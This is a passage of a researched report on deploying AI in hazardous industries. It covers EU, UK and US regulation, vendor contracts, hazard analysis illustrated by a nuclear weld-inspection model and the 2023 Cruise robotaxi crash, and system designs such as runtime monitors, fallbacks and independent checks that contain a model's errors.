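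EASA responded with NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA published it in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them, but not for more autonomous systems.

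The proposal is a general framework, and a second proposal is needed to apply it to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned the second for 2026. As of September, EASA had not issued it. EASA's consultation draft of June 2026, which covers more autonomous systems, is a concept paper and is not binding either.

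The industry's own standard for machine learning is late too. EUROCAE, a European body, and SAE International, an American one, are writing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE plans further reports for June 2027 containing supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Even after publication, a developer will need to know whether EASA accepts the standard as a way to comply.

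AI in a cockpit has to meet the existing certification rules, including limits on how often failures may occur. EASA can add special conditions for a design that its rules did not foresee. One candidate is FOR-DEC AI, which the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial designed to help crews organise information and compare options when something goes wrong. Kairós stresses that the pilot still makes the decisions. The pilot's role affects how much evidence EASA would want, but a tool that leaves out the best diversion airport can still contribute to an accident.

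### Nuclear principles and existing law

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to start from established safety and security engineering, plan how people will work with the AI, and design the surrounding system so the plant can tolerate the AI's failures. They also advise developers to manage the model throughout its life and document the argument for its safety. The principles create no new duties. They are useful mainly because a vendor that follows them can expect similar questions from all three regulators.

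Existing nuclear law in Britain can accommodate AI because it sets goals. A licensee must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable and must control modifications to its plant, whether it installs a new pump or a neural network. This is why ONR could examine the weld reader and the waste-sorting proposals in its sandbox without finding a fundamental conflict with the law. Licensees don't have to wait for new legislation, but they do have to work out how the existing requirements apply to AI components.

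A British site is outside the AI Act unless people in the EU use the AI's output. If the supplier also sold the weld reader to a French plant, the buyer would have trouble applying the Act. The weld reader is not a component of the pipe it inspects, and the EU's pressure equipment law excludes equipment designed specifically for nuclear use where a failure could release radioactivity. Annex III covers systems used to supply electricity, but inspecting welds during construction may be too remote from supply to count. The weld reader could therefore fall outside the high-risk category even though a missed crack might endanger thousands of people. Nuclear safety law would still apply to it in full.

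### What is mandatory in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework is voluntary, and CISA's principles on operational technology are advisory. Binding duties come from each industry's regulators.

The owner of a nuclear plant may change its equipment without prior approval only if the change passes a set of tests in federal regulations. One test is that the change must not cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction. That is hard to show for a model whose failure rate nobody has measured, so the owner may have to apply for a licence amendment. Operators of the main electricity grid must follow reliability standards, including those on cybersecurity and changes to control systems, and can be fined for violations. The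 Federal Aviation Administration must approve the design of an airliner and its equipment.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires factories to guard dangerous machines. Its rule for mechanical power presses is old and does not mention AI, but it can still obstruct AI's use. If a device that senses a worker's hand develops a fault, the device must still be able to stop the press, and the press must not begin another stroke until the fault is repaired. Engineers can build a light curtain that detects its own broken circuits, but a neural network can fail to recognise a gloved hand without any circuit breaking, and it may classify the press as clear with high confidence.

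### Functional safety standards

The existing ISO/IEC report on AI in such safety functions describes the problem and some available methods, but it sets no requirements. According to ISO/IEC, Part 1 of the report's planned successor, TS 22440, will set requirements for all three uses of AI that the report distinguishes. Engineers are to use it together with existing functional safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508.

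Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* will give examples. Its project page lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Approval and publication come after that stage. A company can use the drafts to prepare but should not accept a vendor's claim that a product is "certified to TS 22440".

### Responsibility for a purchased model

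Whichever rules apply, a dutyholder that buys a model remains responsible for the risks at its site, even if the supplier has its own duties and may owe compensation to an injured worker. The dutyholder cannot answer an inspector by saying that the supplier considered the model safe.

Under the Paris Convention, which Britain and most western European nuclear countries apply, the operator of an installation is liable for the damage from a nuclear accident even if a supplier caused it, so victims do not sue the supplier. The operator can recover its payments only if a contract expressly allows this or if an individual caused the damage on purpose. A firm that sells weld-reading software may therefore face no claim for the worst accident its product could cause, unless its contract with the operator expressly allows one.

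The AI Act can also give a buyer more responsibility than it expected. Suppose a gas network buys a model sold for sorting maintenance photographs and uses it to decide which leaks need urgent repair. The new purpose may make the system high-risk, in which case the network becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original vendor must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The buyer should check for such a restriction before changing how it uses the model.

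### Judging the product

British nuclear regulators expect a licensee to be an "intelligent customer", meaning it understands what it is buying well enough to specify, judge and reject it. The licensee may hire specialists but must keep enough knowledge among its own staff to question their advice. A company that relies on the vendor to judge whether the vendor's own evidence is good enough has lost this ability.

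For the weld reader, the licensee needs a radiographer to work with a data scientist who understands how developers test models, because a radiographer might accept a high detection score without asking which films produced it, and a data scientist might not know that thick welds give fainter images. Together, they should notice that the existing tests included no defect-free welds.

### Obtaining evidence despite trade secrets

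Vendors often refuse to reveal how a model works because competitors could copy it. Sometimes this secrecy does little harm to safety. For example, a buyer can learn very little from the weights about whether a model finds cracks, so it may not need them. But the buyer does need to know where the training images came from, which conditions they cover, how the vendor tested the model, and what errors the vendor already knows about.

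The vendor can provide this without publishing it, either by letting the buyer's engineers read documents at its offices or by showing the documents to an independent assessor who signs a confidentiality agreement and reports only the conclusions. The buyer can also test the model on images the vendor has never seen, which reveals no secrets and prevents the vendor from tuning the model to the test. If a vendor refuses all of these, the buyer should not accept secrecy as a reason to lower the standard of evidence, but it can still use the model in a role where other safeguards catch its mistakes.

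The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its AI components to set out in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider will receive. In 2026, the European Union added fines for breaking this rule. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The rule gives rights to the provider, not the deployer, so a plant operator that buys a finished system has to secure equivalent rights in its own contract.

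The time to ask for a vendor's files is before signing, when the vendor has a reason to share them because it wants the sale. After the plant has reorganised its work around the model, the vendor can refuse at little risk.

### Controlling updates

When a vendor updates a model, it changes a component of the dutyholder's plant. Retraining can alter any of the model's answers, so evidence about the old version is no longer enough to show that the system is safe. Under the AI Act, an update can also end an older system's exemption if it significantly changes the design. A British nuclear licensee must assess a modification according to its importance for safety before making it, and a change to an aircraft's approved design needs approval.

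The contract should therefore forbid the vendor from changing the model without the dutyholder's written consent. This has to cover remote updates and changes to any outside model the product depends on. A vendor that builds its product on another company's cloud service may not know when the underlying model changes. Before each update, the vendor should give the dutyholder a description of the changes and enough time to repeat its own tests. The dutyholder also needs the right to refuse the update, or to return to the previous version if the new one performs badly.

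Refusing an update is not always safe, because the update may fix a security flaw. The contract can require the vendor to deliver security fixes separately from changes to the model's behaviour where technically possible. It should also settle what happens when support ends, because a nuclear plant can operate for sixty years and few software firms last that long. The vendor can deposit the model and its documentation with a third party, which releases them to the dutyholder if the vendor closes. The deposit is useful only if the dutyholder has people who can run and test the model without the vendor.

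### Three deployments compared

The rules and responsibilities differ considerably between a camera system that stops a press when it detects a hand, an AI that controls power flows on a grid, and a cockpit aid that compares diversion airports for the crew.

| | Machine guard | Grid controller | Cockpit aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027; AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | Electricity law now; AI Act from 2 December 2027 if the controller is a safety component | Aircraft certification rules now; EASA's AI specifications still in preparation |
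| US law | OSHA rules on machine guarding | Mandatory grid reliability standards | Federal Aviation Administration certification |
| Answers for the design | Machine or guard manufacturer | AI provider | Company that holds the design approval |
| Answers for the use | Factory owner, as employer | Grid operator | Airline |
| Main point for the contract | Evidence about the vision model, which EU machinery law may not oblige its supplier to give | Documentation from systems exempt because of their age | No change to the model without approval of the new design |

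## Tracing how a model's errors could cause harm

A dutyholder needs to know what harm a model's errors could do before it can decide how accurate the model has to be. In hazard analysis, engineers start with a harm they want to prevent, such as a leak of radioactive water, and trace it back through the plant and its staff to a particular wrong output. ONR concluded from its sandbox that established risk assessment methods still work for systems containing AI. Engineers use some of these methods to find failures and others to find unsafe decisions.

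### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram with the harm at the top. The analyst lists what could directly cause it and joins the causes with an AND gate if all of them must happen together, or an OR gate if any one is enough. The analyst then repeats this for each cause until reaching events whose likelihood someone can estimate.

For the weld reader, the event at the top is a leak of radioactive water through a weld. This can happen only if the weld has a defect that can grow through the wall, the radiographic inspection passes it, and later checks also miss it. Any one of several problems is enough to make the inspection pass a bad weld. The crack may lie at an angle to the X-rays and barely show on the film. Either of the two models may wrongly pass the defect. The software may attach a correct result to the wrong weld. Improving the models would not prevent the problems caused by the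 angled crack or the misfiled result.

To estimate the probability of the top event, the analyst multiplies the probabilities at each AND gate, which is valid only if the events are independent. But the models and the radiographer who checks them may both miss a tight crack that is faint on film. Their misses then tend to coincide, so multiplying the probabilities underestimates the chance of a leak.

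An analyst can also forget a branch. Adelard suggests borrowing guidewords from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method in which a team applies words such as "more", "less" and "other" to every flow in a system. Applying "other" to the images entering the weld reader might lead someone to ask what happens when a film comes from a type of pipe that was not in the model's training data.

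### Harm with nothing broken

Fault trees traditionally deal with parts that break. Carmakers needed something more, because a driver-assistance system can fail to detect a pedestrian while every part works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, deals with hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the designers specified the wrong behaviour or the system cannot perform well enough in some conditions. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions.

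*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides sensor problems between two safety standards. A light detector that has lost sensitivity comes under ISO 26262, while airborne droplets that scatter a sensor's beam come under ISO 21448. Either problem could keep the vehicle from detecting a pedestrian, but replacing the detector would fix only the first.

In ISO 21448, a triggering condition is a circumstance, such as fog, that sets off the dangerous behaviour. Developers have to look for these conditions, evaluate how the system responds, and change the design if the risk is too high. They also have to monitor vehicles on the road, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes in its summary of the standard. The hardest scenarios to deal with are unsafe ones that nobody has thought of. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate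 Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a way to search for them by generating obstacle layouts in a simulator and flagging any in which the navigation software breaks a safety limit.

The standard applies only to road vehicles, and ISO has marked it for revision, but the idea is useful elsewhere. Suppose the weld reader misses a crack in a thick-walled pipe because thick metal gives a fainter image. The scanner works and the software runs as its developers wrote it, so a maintenance team would find nothing to repair. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the weld reader, this might include a technician who photographs a film with a phone because the scanner is busy.

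### Looking for unsafe decisions with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than as chains of component failures. *RL-STPA* (2026) sets out the five steps of STPA. Analysts define the losses and hazards, diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback they get, and identify control actions that could be unsafe. They then work out why those actions might occur and write requirements to prevent them.

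For the third step, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives a checklist of four ways an action can cause a hazard. For the weld reader, the main control action is clearing a weld for service.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The system refuses to clear a sound weld, and a crew replaces it with a worse one |
| Someone or something gives it when it is dangerous | The system clears a weld that contains a crack |
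| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The system clears a weld before heat treatment, which then opens a crack |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The clearance stays on file after a crew has ground out and rewelded the joint |

In the last two examples, the model reads the film correctly, so higher accuracy would not help. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly. The dutyholder needs a rule that any later work on a weld cancels its clearance, and a records system that enforces the rule.

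STPA is a worst-case analysis and does not produce probabilities, so a dutyholder that has to quantify the model's accuracy will still need a fault tree or a similar method.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi crossed a junction in San Francisco beside a human-driven car. The car hit a woman on the pedestrian crossing at the far side and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at about 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs these events from reports that Cruise commissioned.

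Pulling over was meant to be the safe response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying still partly by where the impact occurred. It mistook this collision for a side impact and chose to pull over. The technical investigators identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman argues that this shows why developers must consider functional insufficiencies as well as failures.

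In STPA terms, "pull over" is a control action that can be unsafe whether or not the vehicle does it. A robotaxi that stays put may block a fire engine, and the city had already complained about stranded Cruise vehicles, but moving may drag someone trapped underneath. After hitting anything that could be a person, the vehicle could reasonably be required to stay still until someone confirms where that person is. In the Cruise crash, remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the dragging had already begun. Koopman's later *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

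Some Cruise staff thought it was unrealistic to expect the vehicle to track a pedestrian through such a collision. But an analyst could have written the requirement by asking what would happen if the vehicle moved with a person beneath it, without imagining the other car.

Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles a year would have anywhere from one such collision every two years to five a year.

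California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped its driverless fleet and recalled the software on 950 vehicles to install an update that would have kept the robotaxi still. The company had left the dragging out of its written report to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reporting, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge over the report and agreed to pay another $500,000, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, Mathews (2024) reported in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*. Cruise had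 stopped operating by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025).

### Defining the operating domain

A requirement such as "find 90% of defects" means little until the dutyholder specifies which films it covers. The dutyholder does this by defining an operating domain, which lists the conditions in which the system is designed and shown to work. Adelard advises keeping normal operation within conditions that are both safe for the system to operate in and covered by tests showing it to be effective. It warns that a model may still fail on unusual cases within those conditions.

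Each limit should be something a technician can measure. For the weld reader, the domain might cover butt welds in one grade of stainless steel, with walls 10 to 40 millimetres thick, recorded on films that pass a set contrast test and are scanned on one model of scanner. A technician can check all of these before the film reaches the AI. A limit such as "good-quality films" would leave whoever is on shift to decide which films qualify.

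Software that tries to recognise unfamiliar images is a weaker safeguard, because it learns what is familiar from the same kind of training data as the model. Adelard advises against relying on it heavily. The dutyholder can sometimes change the surroundings to suit the model instead, for example by adding lights where a camera performs poorly in the dark.

A narrow domain is easier to test but saves less work. If a fifth of a project's welds are too thick for the model's domain, radiographers must read those films themselves, and the company has to keep enough radiographers to do it.

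### Turning a hazard into a requirement on the model

Standards offer little help in turning a hazard analysis into a target for the model. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI safety, assumes developers have already analysed the hazards of the whole vehicle. It does not explain how to use that analysis to set the target.

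Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a system that detects "No Entry" signs with a camera on a taxiing aircraft and warns the crew if the aircraft approaches one. Pai uses a fault tree to derive a limit for the AI component of 2 missed signs in every 10,000 taxi operations from the aircraft-level safety target.

The system confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six of twelve images, so it misses a sign only when the model fails on seven or more. If the model misses each image with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of missing the sign is the sum of C(12, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(12 − *k*) for *k* from 7 to 12, where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of twelve. This chance just meets the budget when *p* is about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which lowers the chance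 of missing a sign to about 1 in 20,000.

A model that misses one image in ten can therefore meet a target of 2 in 10,000, but only because it gets twelve attempts and its errors are assumed to be independent. As with the sludge drops, that assumption is doubtful, because glare that hides the sign in one image may hide it in all of them. In the worst case, the model misses either every image or none, and the chance of missing the sign is 10%, or 500 times the target. If the weld reader gets only one film of each weld, it can't make up for a miss with further attempts.

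### Which missed defects matter

The following figures for the weld reader are invented. Suppose a project produces 10,000 radiographs and 200 of them (2%) show an actionable defect. A system that finds 90% of these meets the industry target but misses 20, and whether that is acceptable depends on which defects it misses.

| Defect | Present | Found | Missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
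| Pores (gas bubbles) | 120 | 117 | 3 | 97.5% |
| Wormholes (long gas cavities) | 40 | 37 | 3 | 92.5% |
| Lack of fusion | 25 | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| Cracks | 15 | 8 | 7 | 53% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 20 | 90% |

Cracks and unfused areas are flat, with sharp edges that concentrate stress, so they are more likely than rounded pores to grow as the pipe heats and cools. These flat defects make up 14 of the 20 misses. The average doesn't show this because pores are easy to see and outnumber cracks by eight to one.

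The harm a missed defect could cause also depends on its location. Suppose half of all the flat defects, whether found or missed, are in pipes that will carry radioactive water. Then 7 of the 20 missed defects could lead to a radioactive leak. The dutyholder can calculate the detection rate it needs from the number of leaks it will accept. Suppose it will accept an average of 0.01 radioactive leaks per project, and its engineers estimate that each missed flat defect has a 1% chance of leaking after all later checks. The inspection can then miss only one flat defect in the radioactive pipes. Those pipes contain 20 flat defects, so the system has to find 19, or 95%. It currently finds 13, or 65%, so the expected number of leaks is 0.07, seven times the limit.

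The requirement might then be: "On films within the operating domain, the system shall find at least 95% of actionable cracks and lack-of-fusion defects." The dutyholder can test this, but may struggle to prove the rate with so few cracks available. If the model cannot reach 95%, the dutyholder could inspect the radioactive pipes with ultrasound as well.

### Choosing the decision threshold

A classifier usually gives each image a score, and the developers choose the threshold above which the system reports a defect. ONR calls the resulting balance between false negatives and false positives the operating point. To keep the example simple, suppose the weld reader gives each of the 10,000 films one score between 0 and 1. These figures are invented too.

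| Threshold | Defects found | Defects missed | False alarms on the other 9,800 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 160 | 40 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 490 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 6 | 1,960 |

The best threshold depends on the radiographer's role. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 finds 14 more defects and adds 1,470 false alarms, or 105 for each extra defect. If a radiographer reviews every alarm and spends five minutes on each, finding an extra defect takes about nine hours, a modest amount of work to keep a crack out of a radioactive pipe. If alarms lead directly to repairs, crews could cut out more than a thousand sound welds.

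Adelard warns against treating a model's confidence values as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations. A score of 0.8, for example, does not mean an 80% chance of a defect. Only tests on labelled films can show how a threshold affects the model's errors. Counting false alarms requires films of welds without defects, which the real weld reader's tests have not included.

A threshold that works in one part of the operating domain may fail in another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) makes this point about vehicle laser sensors and proposes a statistical test of whether a threshold chosen under one condition still meets its target under another. For welds, the dutyholder would check thin and thick pipes separately. Lowering the threshold also does little for a defect that barely changes the model's score. If tight cracks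 score about the same as clean metal, the system can catch them only by flagging most of the clean films.

### Failures that nobody can list in advance

Adelard raises a serious objection to all this analysis. Engineers cannot identify every way a model might fail unless they have a complete specification. A static model makes the same mistake every time it is given the same image, but nobody can predict which images will cause mistakes, so Adelard considers it more practical to treat the failures as random.

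Harmful outputs are much easier to list than their causes. The weld reader can give a film only three results: cleared, acceptable defect or actionable defect. If it clears a film that shows a crack, the danger to the plant is the same whether the cause was a scratch on the film or a gap in the training data. Analysts using STPA therefore identify unsafe actions before looking for their causes. Nolte and colleagues also favour starting from the behaviour of the whole system. They argue that much of the uncertainty people attribute to AI comes from the open world in which vehicles drive, and would affect conventional software too. A weld shop is far more controlled than a street, so the weld reader is easier to analyse than a robotaxi.

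The reply is weaker for systems with many possible outputs. A language model that drafts maintenance instructions can be wrong in more ways than anyone could list. An analyst can group the errors by consequence, such as a wrong bolt tension or a missing instruction to isolate the power, but cannot be sure that the groups cover every error.

Starting from the model's outputs also doesn't show how often each one will occur. The dutyholder has to estimate that from tests, and can treat failures as random only while the films in service resemble those in the tests. If a supplier changes its welding process and the new cracks look different on film, the model could miss every crack in that batch of pipe while its average detection rate barely changes.

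## Designing the system to contain wrong outputs

Nobody can list every image that will mislead a model, so designers assume that some outputs will be wrong and build the rest of the system to stop these errors from causing harm. Most current guidance for hazardous industries takes this approach. The safety argument depends on limits, conventional equipment and working procedures as well as the model's accuracy.

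### Why guidance relies on the whole system

Adelard concludes that, with current methods, nobody can show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. A dutyholder may still be able to justify using one by making any of three arguments about the wider system. The first is that a wrong output is harmless, for example because the model adjusts a pump within a range where every speed is safe. The second is that other equipment or people will stop a wrong output before it does harm. The third is that the AI removes more risk than it adds, perhaps by keeping workers away from radiation. Many systems have several hazards and so need a mixture of these arguments.

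Showing that every output is harmless does not give the dutyholder a reason to use AI because, as Adelard points out, a random number generator would be just as safe within the same limits.

In its sandbox report, ONR says that research has not yet found suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. But the nuclear industry can use AI in a wide range of applications if it combines AI with other technologies. ONR also sees signs that suitable system design may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

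The surrounding system can do more to contain the AI's failures if some part of it can detect them. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates a deployment's risk by combining whether failures can be detected with the effect on safety functions.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors or people can detect the failure | Low | Low | Medium |
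| The failure is hard or impossible to detect | Low | Medium | High |

A command to open a valve beyond its permitted range is easy to detect. But when an AI system clears a pipe radiograph that shows a faint crack, its output looks the same as a correct clearance, so the mistake may stay hidden until the pipe leaks.

### How a monitor architecture works

A monitor is a separate component that checks the AI's inputs or outputs and can block or replace them. A fallback is the simpler action or system that takes over when the AI cannot be relied on. Suppose an AI drives a vehicle carrying drums of waste through a storage building, and the main hazard is hitting a wall and splitting a drum.

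The system first checks the AI's inputs. Conventional software can confirm that the camera is sending new images and that the vehicle is inside the mapped area. Adelard notes that software may be unable to tell from an image whether the lighting is within the tested range. A light meter solves this by providing a reading that the software can compare with that range.

Next, the system limits the AI's outputs. It might cap the speed at 2 metres per second and reject any route through a prohibited area. It might also limit how quickly a command can change, because small amounts of noise in a model's inputs can make its output swing back and forth.

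A switching rule determines when the fallback takes over. At its full speed of 2 metres per second, the vehicle may be unable to stop in time if the fallback takes over 3 metres from a wall. If the brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor measures the distance every half second and the brakes take another half second to respond, the vehicle can travel 2 metres more before it starts to slow. With an allowance of 0.2 metres for measurement error, the monitor has to act at 4.2 metres.

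This calculation is valid only because the output limit caps the speed. If the AI could reach 3 metres per second, braking would take 4.5 metres and the delays another 3, so the monitor would have to act at 7.7 metres.

For this vehicle, the fallback is to brake and stay still. Stopping is not safe for some other systems, such as an aircraft in flight or a pump that cools hot fuel. The fallback must also work without whatever has failed, so a backup that steers by the same camera is useless when the camera is dirty. Often no conventional system can do the AI's job, so the fallback is a person, who needs enough time and information to take over.

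The designers also have to plan how the AI regains control. If it did so as soon as the vehicle was 4.3 metres from the wall, control could pass back and forth several times a minute. They might instead require a distance of 6 metres and a reset by someone who has found out what went wrong. CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. The plant has to maintain and practise that alternative, or it may not work when needed.

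### Simplex and runtime assurance

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the plant because it performs better, and a simple controller that engineers can analyse thoroughly is the backup. Decision logic monitors the plant and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the plant safe.

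Engineers can define mathematically when it is too late to switch to the simple controller. Let *x* be the state of the plant, such as its position and speed. They look for a function *V*(*x*), similar to a measure of energy, that never increases while the simple controller is running. They then choose a number *c* such that every state with *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* is within the plant's safety limits. If the switch happens while *V*(*x*) is at or below *c*, the plant stays within those limits. At each check, the logic calculates the highest value *V* could reach before the next check, and switches if that value is above *c*.

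The proof does not rely on any property of the complex controller, so it holds even if that controller is a neural network nobody understands. It does require an accurate description of the plant. If a wet floor halves the vehicle's braking, the vehicle needs 4 metres to stop instead of 2, and the switching distance of 4.2 metres is no longer safe.

Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example of the same principle. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller used control laws based on those of the older 747.

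Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. ASTM International, a standards body, published ASTM F3269, a standard for using it on drones, in 2017 and extended the standard to other aircraft in 2021. Under the standard, developers surround a complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. They apply rigorous methods to these surrounding parts and can then accept weaker evidence about the complex function. This approach is attractive for neural networks, which cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C.

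The F-16 fighter has a similar system that guards against pilot mistakes. It compares the predicted flight path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control.

Runtime assurance works best when a few measurable quantities, such as height or speed, show how close the system is to danger. The weld reader has no such quantity, and a conventional program that could tell a correctly cleared film from one with a missed crack would make the model unnecessary. Monitors can still check that the weld number on the film matches the inspection record, that the pipe is within the operating domain, and that every film has been through the required models. Any film that fails a check goes to a radiographer. These checks will not find a crack that the model missed on a good film.

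Design work is easier to check. If an AI proposes a hundred pipe layouts, a conventional stress calculation can reject the weak ones. Adelard notes that a high failure rate may be acceptable here, because the engineers need only one good design and a reliable way to recognise it.

### The limits of detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software for recognising unfamiliar inputs may use the model's confidence in its answer, measure how far the input is from the training examples in the model's internal calculations, or make small changes to the input and check whether the answer changes. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such software.

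All of these methods assume that the training data resembles normal operation. If the training set includes many badly scratched films but few clean ones, the software may treat clean films as unusual. Adelard adds that better detection can reduce the accuracy of the model's main output.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 films are unlike anything in the training data, and a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It would send 90 unfamiliar films and 495 ordinary ones to a radiographer. That is useful, but ten unfamiliar films would still get through. The 90% detection rate is also uncertain, because developers can measure it only on the kinds of unfamiliar film they thought to collect.

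The model can also misread a film that resembles its training images. A hairline crack in an ordinary pipe may produce an image so similar to those of hundreds of sound welds in the training set that the detector does not flag it.

### Why independence matters

If monitors cannot check the weld reader's answers, the dutyholder can add a second reader, which might be another model, a person or a different inspection method. The more often both readers miss the same defects, the less the second one helps.

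Suppose a project has 200 actionable weld defects and each of two readers misses 10% of them. The first reader misses 20. If the second reader's misses are independent of the first's, it also misses 10% of those 20, which leaves 2 undetected. If it instead misses half of those 20, 10 remain undetected. Each reader detects 90% of the defects in both cases, so testing them separately would not distinguish the two cases. The dutyholder has to test both readers on the same known defects and count how many both miss.

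Two readers can miss the same defects even when neither influences the other. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, warn that a single overall failure rate can hide large differences between situations, such as heavy rain and clear weather for a vehicle's camera. In the weld example, suppose 160 of the defects are in thin pipes, where each reader misses 5%, and 40 are in thick pipes, where each misses 30%. Each reader still misses 20 of the 200. If their misses are independent within each type of pipe, both miss 160 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.4 defects in thin pipes and 40 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 3.6 in thick ones. The total is 4, twice the simple estimate.

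Training a second model on the same images in a different order makes the two models differ somewhat, but Adelard considers the effect unpredictable. Both models will probably make the same mistake if its cause is an incomplete requirement or a wrong label in the training data. A second inspection method that uses different physics gives better protection. Ultrasound relies on echoes from inside the metal, so it can find a crack that barely shows on film because of its angle to the X-rays. Ultrasound has its own weaknesses, though. For example, coarse-grained welds scatter the sound.

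A second reader also adds false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 films without an actionable defect, and these errors are independent, about 955 films will have at least one false alarm. The dutyholder could reduce this number by requiring both readers to agree before they report a defect, but then the system would miss any defect that either reader missed.

### What the gamma check can catch

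The waste-sorting proposal from ONR's sandbox has this problem, because the gamma detector measures only the items the model picks out. An intermediate-level item reaches the right place only if both the model and the detector recognise it.

Suppose a batch of 1,000 items contains 50 intermediate-level items, and the model, at the current detection performance of about 80%, picks out 40 of them along with 60 low-level items. The gamma detector measures all 100, confirms the 40 and returns the 60 to the low-level waste. This corrects every false positive, but the 10 intermediate-level items the model missed stay in the low-level waste because the detector never measures them.

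Even a perfect detector could confirm only the items it receives, so the whole process would still find at most 80%. ONR describes defence in depth as independent levels of protection that must all fail before harm occurs. The gamma check is not one of those levels for an item that the model overlooks.

The manual process has the same gamma check but puts nothing in the wrong category, so the people who pick out the items must be overlooking very few, if any. Replacing them with a model that finds 80% removes the step that prevented misses, even though the gamma detector is unchanged. In its report, ONR does not say whether the 80% applies to single images or to whole items. If it applies to images, using several views of each item might raise the figure, as long as the errors do not repeat across views.

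The proposal's aim is to sort faster and still put nothing in the wrong category, so the designers need a check on the waste that the model leaves behind. They could measure each container of low-level waste before it leaves the site. If this found 90% of the ten overlooked items, one would remain. However, surrounding metal can shield an item deep inside a container, so measuring the waste in a thin layer on a conveyor would probably work better. Gamma measurements can also miss items that emit mostly alpha or beta radiation. The designers would have to use the waste's history to rule out such items, or measure them another way.

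Another option is to reverse the model's task, so that it picks out items that are clearly low-level and everything else goes to the gamma detector. If the model missed a low-level item, the only consequence would be an extra measurement. It could still mistake an intermediate-level item for a low-level one, but the designers could make this rare by setting a strict threshold, which would mean measuring more waste.

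Before relaxing the strict early controls that ONR recommends, the operators would have to measure the items the model did not pick out. If they measured only the items it picked out, their records would contain no missed items, even if the model had missed many.

### Attacks that defeat several layers at once

Calculations that assume safety layers fail independently do not apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker can look for a weakness that several layers share. CISA and its partners warn that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to bypass safety measures.

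| Route of attack | How it can defeat several layers | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
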